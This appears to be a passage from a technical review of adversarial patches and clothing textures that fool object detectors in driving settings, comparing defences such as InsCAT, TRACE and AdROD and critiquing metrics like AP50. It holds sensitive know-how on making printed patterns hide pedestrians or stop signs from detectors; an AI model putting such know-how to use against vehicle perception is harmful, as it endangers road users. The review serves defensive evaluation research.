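A new pattern should do less harm to a detector trained this way if the training patterns vary enough that the network learns to rely on the body. If they all share the same grain or colours, the network may learn to filter out only those features, not those of a different pattern. An ordinary patterned coat on a hook could still cause a false alarm unless the texture-only examples include ordinary fabrics.

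Removing all information about texture would be a mistake, since a coat's colour may be the easiest way to pick out a distant pedestrian against a grey road. Similarly, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that background context can be useful evidence or a misleading cue, and that methods which suppress it blindly also destroy useful features. The pull in InsCAT should preserve some information about clothing, because its target features come from a person who is still wearing ordinary clothes.

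Another way to change the features is to reduce how many of them affect the result. Choi, Lan and Tian (2025) argue in *Improving Deep Detector Robustness via Detection-Related Discriminant Maximization and Reorganization* that detectors are vulnerable because their output depends on internal features unrelated to the objects. They report that their method improved robustness on KITTI, a driving dataset, by up to 12.4% without adversarial training and 28.0% with it. The method probably wouldn't remove a texture shortcut by itself. If only people wear the pattern in the training data, a feature that responds to it looks highly relevant to finding people, so the method would need counterexamples to identify that feature as misleading.

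### Treating patch variation as a confounder

*TRACE* uses a technique from economics and medicine for separating causes from correlations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training course raises wages. Motivated people are more likely to take the course, but they might have earned more without it. Motivation is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

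A lottery for free places can solve this problem. Chance decides who wins, and winning affects wages only by getting more people to take the course. If winners are 50 percentage points more likely than losers to take it and earn 100 euros a month more on average, the course raises monthly wages by an average of 100/0.5, or 200 euros, for those who took it because they won. The lottery is an instrumental variable, which must change who takes the course, be unrelated to the confounders, and affect wages only through the course.

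*TRACE* treats a patch's location, rotation and brightness as confounders. Its instrument is the change that the patch causes in the features from the detector's backbone:

*Z* = *F*adv − *F*clean.

*F*adv stands for the features of an image with the patch, and *F*clean for those of the same image without it. The supposed cause is *T* = *F*clean + *Z*, and the outcome is the detector's output.

According to the slides for *TRACE*, the software first generates a varied set of patches and calculates *Z*. One network, *g*, turns *Z* into a feature change that lowers the detector's confidence as much as possible. A second network, *h*, takes the result and is meant to restore the confidence. Confidence here is the probability that a box contains an object multiplied by the probability of the correct class.

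After this competition, part of *h* can generate features that help the detector. The software then works backwards from such features to find changes to the input image that would produce them, and fine-tunes the detector on the altered images. This uses 10% of the usual training data and adds no computation when the detector is in use.

The causal argument is much weaker than the one for the lottery. *TRACE* claims that *Z* is independent of the detector's errors because *Z* arises in the backbone, while the errors arise mainly in later layers. But the later layers use the backbone's output, so a change in the backbone can easily affect them. The patches are also optimised to cause errors, so *Z* and the errors are likely to be linked. Finally, *TRACE* attributes *Z* to the patch's location, brightness and angle, which are the confounders that a valid instrument must be unrelated to.

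The other two conditions are more plausible, because *Z* changes the features and, in this architecture, can affect the output only through them. Still, the results are better evidence that the method is a useful form of adversarial training than that it successfully estimates causal effects.

The comparison method, ImageAT, trains on images with the same patches pasted in. *TRACE* reports that, in tests on 500 single-object images, its method kept confidence steadier than ImageAT did when the patch moved, turned or changed brightness. ImageAT was often weak when the patch was rotated more than 30 degrees in either direction, which was the limit used in training. TRACE also resisted new patches better. These had smoother shapes than the training patches, which looked like pixel noise, because their loss included printability and total variation terms.

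TRACE's accuracy on unaltered COCO images shows what this protection costs. The last column is AP50 averaged over all 80 kinds of object.

| Detector | Training | Precision | Recall | Mean AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Ordinary | 74.5% | 59.5% | 65.8% |
| YOLOv5 | ImageAT | 66.3% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| YOLOv5 | TRACE | 65.9% | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| YOLOv8 | Ordinary | 72.8% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| YOLOv8 | ImageAT | 63.4% | 50.6% | 54.0% |
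| YOLOv8 | TRACE | 65.1% | 54.4% | 58.0% |

With TRACE, the detectors missed 8 to 10 more of every 100 objects in ordinary photographs, and a larger share of their boxes were false. TRACE did better than ImageAT on YOLOv8 and about as well on YOLOv5. If the same holds for pedestrians, a car would find more people with patches but miss more people in ordinary clothes, which would be a bad tradeoff on roads where attacks are rare.

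The researchers tested TRACE physically in a mock-up of an unstaffed shop, where they moved patches across snacks filmed by a webcam. In one of the five cases shown, only TRACE still detected the object. In three others, ImageAT also detected it, but with much lower confidence. These results support the claim that the method works outside simulation, but only for small objects in a controlled setting.

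The texture shortcut arises because patches are placed only on objects. TRACE may not address this, because its confounders describe how a patch appears on an object. Training could even strengthen the shortcut, since the network *h* learns to raise the detector's confidence from features that a patch has changed, and nothing in the published procedure penalises the detector for finding an object where there is only a patch.

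The shop test would not reveal this, because it counts only frames in which the detector misses the object. Researchers could find out by running the ordinary, ImageAT and TRACE versions of the detector on patches attached to empty shelves and comparing how often each reports a snack.

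## How defences are tested on driving data

A car's detector has to find people who are small, distant and often partly hidden, but most results described so far come from photographs or films of people close to the camera. On driving data, a defence's score depends on which images researchers choose, how they add the adversarial pattern and which errors they count.

### The images

Four of the five datasets in this table come from cameras on vehicles. The exception is the Inria Person dataset (INRIAPerson), which many attack papers use and in which people usually appear large in the frame.

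| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Height of a 1.7 m person at 20 m | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIAPerson | 631 × 647 on average | Not a car camera | Boxes around people |
| KITTI | 1,234 × 373 on average | 61 pixels | Flat and 3D boxes |
| BDD100K | 1,280 × 720 | Varies with the camera | Flat boxes |
| nuScenes | 1,600 × 900 | 108 pixels | 3D boxes |
| Cityscapes | 2,048 × 1,024 | 192 pixels | Outline of each person |

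The first four image sizes come from Cao, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which averages them over images in which YOLOv3 found at least one person. The heights follow from the cameras' focal lengths (about 720 pixels for KITTI, 1,270 for the front camera of nuScenes and 2,260 for Cityscapes). They show how tall a pedestrian appears at roughly the stopping distance of a car travelling at 50 km/h, not the average height of the people in each dataset.

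The labels affect the scores too. A KITTI pedestrian 61 pixels high is about 24 pixels wide, so a predicted box of the right size that is 8 pixels off to one side has an IoU of about 0.5. nuScenes has 3D boxes that researchers have to project onto the image, which usually gives looser boxes than drawing them by hand. Cityscapes outlines would let researchers place a texture on a person's body instead of in a rectangle, but none of the tests described below uses them.

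Cao and colleagues use the detector's own boxes on unaltered images instead of the datasets' labels, as the AdvTexture experiments did. This makes datasets with different labels easier to compare, but probably leaves out many pedestrians in driving images.

According to the P³A paper, patches optimised on INRIAPerson work poorly on driving images because people in driving images fill less of the picture. P³A therefore adds a border to about half of the training photographs, enlarging the canvas to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels. A person 300 pixels high in the photograph is then only 100 pixels high once a detector shrinks the canvas to 640 pixels. P³A's loss also multiplies the detector's confidence in a box by that box's overlap with the largest person in the image.

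The patches in the table come from INRIAPerson photographs and Faster R-CNN. P³A builds on T-SEA, an earlier attack. An attack succeeds on an image if at least one person in it has no overlapping box.

| Test images | T-SEA | P³A |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 34.12% | 43.70% |
| BDD100K | 57.26% | 67.69% |
| nuScenes | 49.96% | 64.54% |

These results support the argument that a defence tested only against patches made for close-up photographs may look stronger than it is. But P³A changes the loss as well as the image size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the border. Image size also can't explain why both attacks succeeded far more often on BDD100K than on KITTI, since images in the two datasets are almost equally wide.

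### Pasted, rendered, simulated and printed patterns

The easiest test is to paste a flat patch into photographs. It can be run on thousands of images, but it doesn't reproduce the effects of printing, lighting or folds in cloth. Wang and colleagues, who developed ARMOR, point out that a pasted patch keeps its full resolution and acts as a source of light, while a printed one reflects the light around it. In their test on a car roof, the printed patch was nearly as effective as the pasted one.

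The viewing angle can matter much more. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) printed adversarial patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs of each object and recorded how often an image classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer.

They then compared the photographs with two kinds of artificial image from the same camera positions. For the first, they warped a flat patch to fit the angle and pasted it on. For the second, they reconstructed the scene in 3D from soft coloured blobs and fixed the patch to the object's surface. To keep the patch from floating in front of the object, the software confines the patch's blobs to a thin layer around the surface and penalises changes elsewhere in the scene.

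| Distance | Angle from the front | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

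At close range and from the side, the pasted patch seemed to work in most images, but the printed patch almost never did. *AdvScene* reports 99.30% agreement between the reconstruction and the photographs, but this figure compares only the overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. The mean agreement across the study's eight combinations of distance and angle is 93.7% for the reconstruction and 81.0% for pasting.

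Beyond 3 metres, the pasted patch matched the printed one more closely than the reconstruction did. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. This is a serious limitation for road tests, where nearly everything is more than 3 metres away. The objects were also rigid and the network was a classifier, so the percentages don't apply to detecting a person in a patterned shirt.

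Yuan and Zhang also reconstructed 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset and rendered 2,457 views of each. They subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch, which matters because a detector often misses distant signs anyway. The patches worked best near the view the researchers had optimised them for, and their effect fell faster in some directions than in others. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way hides more of the sign than moving it the other way. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer detector, were also vulnerable from different views. A defence could therefore score well or badly depending on where the test camera was.

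Test results also depend on how researchers make the patch. In Yuan and Zhang's tests on everyday objects, patches optimised without random changes of view had almost no effect when seen from other positions. Varying the angle, position and size during optimisation produced most of the improvement, while adding only blur and camera noise made almost no difference. A defence that stops a patch made without the geometric changes may only be stopping an attack that would have failed without the defence.

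Rendering a whole garment on a human model reproduces the folds and the way a pattern disappears as the wearer turns. It also lets researchers remove the body and keep the cloth, which a test for the texture shortcut needs. But a rendered figure can have unnaturally sharp edges or the wrong shadows when placed in a real street photograph. If the defence also trained the detector on images from the same renderer, the detector may have learned to recognise these flaws, which would inflate its score.

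Driving simulators also render the street, so researchers can repeat one scene with a different pattern, distance or time of day. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, used CARLA to build a test set with over 20,000 locations, 15 distances and 40 angles. An attacker can't use CARLA to calculate how each part of a texture affects the detector's output, so the researchers rendered the car with a second program that allows this. They passed both position and lighting from CARLA to this program. Earlier work had passed only the position, so the car was lit the same way at night as in sunshine.

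The test covers patterns on cars, not on people. A simulator leaves out much of the variety of real streets and the noise of a real camera. A detector trained on photographs may also perform differently on computer graphics, even without an attack.

Printed patterns avoid most of these problems, but filming them is slow, and driving at a pedestrian to test a detector that might fail is unethical. Researchers therefore film a few people in a few places, or use signs instead. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, while a second network that outlines objects still found the sign. These distances are much more relevant to braking than those in most clothing tests, but the test used only one sign, and its pattern was made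 for only one of the two networks.

### Why AP50 can hide the shortcut

All four kinds of test can miss the texture shortcut if every pattern is on a person. For example, two detectors could each find 90 of 100 people in patterned clothes, with confidence above 0.9 and no false boxes. AP50 would be 0.90 for both, even if one relied on the body and the other on the pattern.

The researchers then add 100 empty patterned garments. The body-based detector detects a person in 7 of them, and the pattern-based detector does so in 47. These rates are close to those Huang and colleagues measured for InsCAT and AT-Mix, respectively.

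| Measure | Relies on the body | Relies on the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AP50, people only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AP50 with empty garments, phantoms less confident than people | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AP50 with empty garments, phantoms as confident as people | about 0.84 | about 0.59 |
| Precision at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Texture false positive rate | 7% | 47% |

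Adding texture-only inputs isn't enough if researchers still report only AP50. In the simplified calculation used earlier, the detector gave a person in a familiar pattern a confidence of 0.999 and the same shirt on a fence 0.73. Every phantom then ranks below every real person, so AP50 stays at 0.90. A car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would still react to all 47 phantoms.

Precision and F1 fall, but they depend on how many empty garments the researchers include. With 10 empty garments instead of 100, the pattern-based detector would report about 5 phantoms and its precision would be 0.95. The texture false positive rate doesn't depend on this number, so it measures the shortcut better.

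Cao and colleagues criticise AP and ordinary attack success rates for a different reason. Both count a badly placed box as a miss, which is the IoU problem already seen with AdvTexture. Their practical attack success rate, used in the P³A table above, counts an attack as successful only if no predicted box touches the person.

This correction is sensible for an individual pedestrian, but the measure then counts an image as a success if the patch hides at least one person in it. If a patch hides each person independently with probability 0.2, it succeeds on 20% of images with one person and on 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of images with five. The "practical" rate can therefore exceed the ordinary attack success rate. For P³A patches made with YOLOv3, the practical rate on nuScenes was 60.65% and the ordinary rate was 58.21%. Differences in the number of people per image may also explain some of the gap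 between KITTI and BDD100K.

The new measure is even less informative than AP50 about the texture shortcut. A detector that draws a box around only the chest patch has detected the pattern rather than the person. Its IoU with the ground-truth box for the person is about 0.12, so AP50 counts the box as an error, but Cao and colleagues' rule counts the attack as a failure.

### InsCAT's results

Huang and colleagues tested InsCAT with eight independently generated textures and three families of detector. The tests included INRIAPerson, rendered nuScenes scenes and printed garments. On rendered nuScenes, InsCAT's average precision under attack was 82.3%, compared with 71.2% for the strongest competing method. In the physical tests, its F1 score was 96.6% and its false positive rate was 1.8%.

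These results, together with the drop in texture false positives, are good evidence that the method does more than report a person wherever there is a pattern. An F1 score of 96.6% requires a recall of at least 0.966/(2 − 0.966), or 93.4%, even if precision is perfect. InsCAT therefore missed at most 6.6% of the people in the physical tests at the threshold used, assuming that the score pools all the tests.

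The abstract doesn't say how the researchers rendered the people, whether they adapted any textures to the defended detectors, or how many people and scenes they filmed. Without these details, the figures are hard to compare with other results.

Five of the six InsCAT researchers also worked on AdvSerial, in which Huang and colleagues wrapped textures around 3D garments. They may have tested InsCAT the same way. If they instead pasted a flat patch onto people in nuScenes, that would be a much easier test of the defence.

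The most important question is whether the eight textures were optimised against InsCAT. "Independently generated" could mean that they were not, or only that different methods produced them. The earlier tests of printed clothes against l∞ training showed that optimising against the defence can make a very large difference. If all eight textures were transfer attacks, the 82.3% result is weak evidence of how well InsCAT would work against an attacker who has a copy of the detector.

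An average over eight textures can also hide a weakness to one of them, and an attacker would print that one. For example, if InsCAT scored 88% against seven of the textures and 42.4% against the eighth, its average would still be 82.3%.

The physical false positive rate of 1.8% could have been measured on empty patterned garments, ordinary backgrounds or both. The number of garments matters more than the number of frames, because 18 false detections in 1,000 frames might be spread over many scenes or might all come from one shirt that fooled the detector whenever it was in view.

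### AdROD, from pasted patches to braking

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence with pasted patches, printed patches and a simulated car that brakes. The defence makes it hard for an attacker to know which detector will process the next frame. A small network turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights, producing up to ten different detectors per frame. Each detector also receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled within 4-by-4 blocks. Training uses only normal images, and each detector learns to process its own shuffled version.

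A patch made for the original detector is unlikely to fool all ten detectors. But keeping every box that any of them reported would lower mean AP50 on normal COCO images from 56.2% to 42.4%. The continuous version, AdROD-I, therefore keeps a low-confidence box only if it is among the ten boxes on which the detectors disagree most, and combines the result with the original detector's output. This raises mean AP50 to 54.1%.

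Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with five filters and with ordinary adversarial training on patches. Their main adversarially trained detector was trained with patches only on stop signs. The table gives the attack success rates of pasted patches made to attack the undefended detector.

| Target and patch | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
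| Person, rectangle | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car, free position | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Training on stop signs protected stop signs very well, traffic lights and cars somewhat, and people almost not at all. The square patch hid people more often with this defence than without it.

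Changing the type of attack had a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues covered stop signs with a semi-transparent pattern instead of a solid patch, AdROD did better than the detector trained on stop-sign patches at opacities up to 0.3. A detector trained on patched people did noticeably worse, because both the object and the type of pattern were new to it. More opaque patterns impaired every detector.

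These results are good evidence that narrow adversarial training doesn't generalise, but not that all adversarial training fails to. PBCAT's more varied training did help against unfamiliar clothing, and Wu and colleagues don't compare AdROD with PBCAT.

In AdROD's own adaptive tests, the highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without knowledge of the defence. But when the attacker optimised the patch against ten of the generated detectors instead of two, the rate fell to 15.3%, below that of the simpler attack. This patch was also much weaker against the undefended detector. An attacker with more information could always use the simpler patch, so a worse result suggests that the optimisation was failing. A longer or better-tuned attack might do considerably more damage.

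For the outdoor test, the researchers stuck a printed patch on a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector between 20 and 12 metres. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% within 4 metres. AdROD-I cut the average success rate to 2.5%.

An outside security challenge then tested the attack in footage filmed from a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames against the undefended detector, and in 31.0% and 21.9% against AdROD-I. The protection was clearly weaker than in the researchers' own test, but the percentages are consistent with samples of only 29 and 32 frames, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

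Because ten detectors need a lot of computation, AdROD-I processed only 5.4 images a second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. AdROD-II normally runs just the original detector and tracks what it finds. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, it starts the extra detectors. AdROD-II processed 68.7 images a second without an attack and averaged 13.9 during one. It can't help with an object that the original detector never found.

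In the final test, a simulated car in CARLA approached a patched stop sign. It began to brake after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without a defence, the car failed to stop more often as its speed rose. With either version of AdROD, it never missed the sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still never missed the sign with AdROD-I, but rarely missed it with AdROD-II, which had less time to detect that the sign had vanished. AdROD-II missed more signs at that speed when the detector ran only 5 to 10 times a second.

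The brightness of the simulated patch also affected the result. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of the stops when the researchers moved the patch's brightness 60% of the way towards that of the surroundings, and more than 10% when they matched it completely. A patch pasted at full brightness could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

This sequence of tests is much more informative about driving than a table of average precision, but the outdoor and braking tests used stop signs. Unlike a stop sign, a pedestrian moves, changes shape and may step out when the car is already close. Wu and colleagues also exclude attacks that create false objects. A patterned shirt on a fence might make the ten detectors disagree, and AdROD-I could then keep a false person box. Measuring this would require placing empty garments beside the simulated road.

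### Measurements to report together

A convincing test of a defence for pedestrians would use the same trained detector and the same confidence threshold throughout, and would report:

- **Ordinary driving images.** Precision and recall for people in normal clothes, grouped by their height in pixels. A defence that misses more ordinary pedestrians could cost more lives than it saves.
- **Each pattern separately.** AP50 and the share of wearers missed, for every texture and not just the average. Giving the share of wearers with no overlapping box as well would separate people who vanished from people with badly placed boxes.
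- **Adapted attacks.** Results for patterns optimised against the complete defence, alongside transferred ones. If the adapted pattern does worse than the transferred one, the researchers should improve the attack before they trust the defence.
- **Texture-only inputs.** The false positive rate on the same garments, in the same places, without the wearer. Ordinary busy fabrics and an undefended detector would show how much of the error comes from adversarial training.
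- **Matched pairs.** The share of scenes in which the detector finds the wearer and also reports nobody when the garment is empty. If the two errors were independent, the body-based detector in the earlier example would pass 84% of pairs and the pattern-based one 48%.
- **Distance and time.** How far away the detector first finds the wearer, and the longest run of missed frames before the car reaches its stopping distance.
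- **Braking.** Collisions with wearers and false stops for empty garments, each compared with the same scene without the pattern.

Every physical result should be reported with the number of people, garments and places tested. If a detector finds no person in any of 100 independently chosen empty garments, its true false positive rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The same result on 100 frames of one garment would support a much weaker claim.
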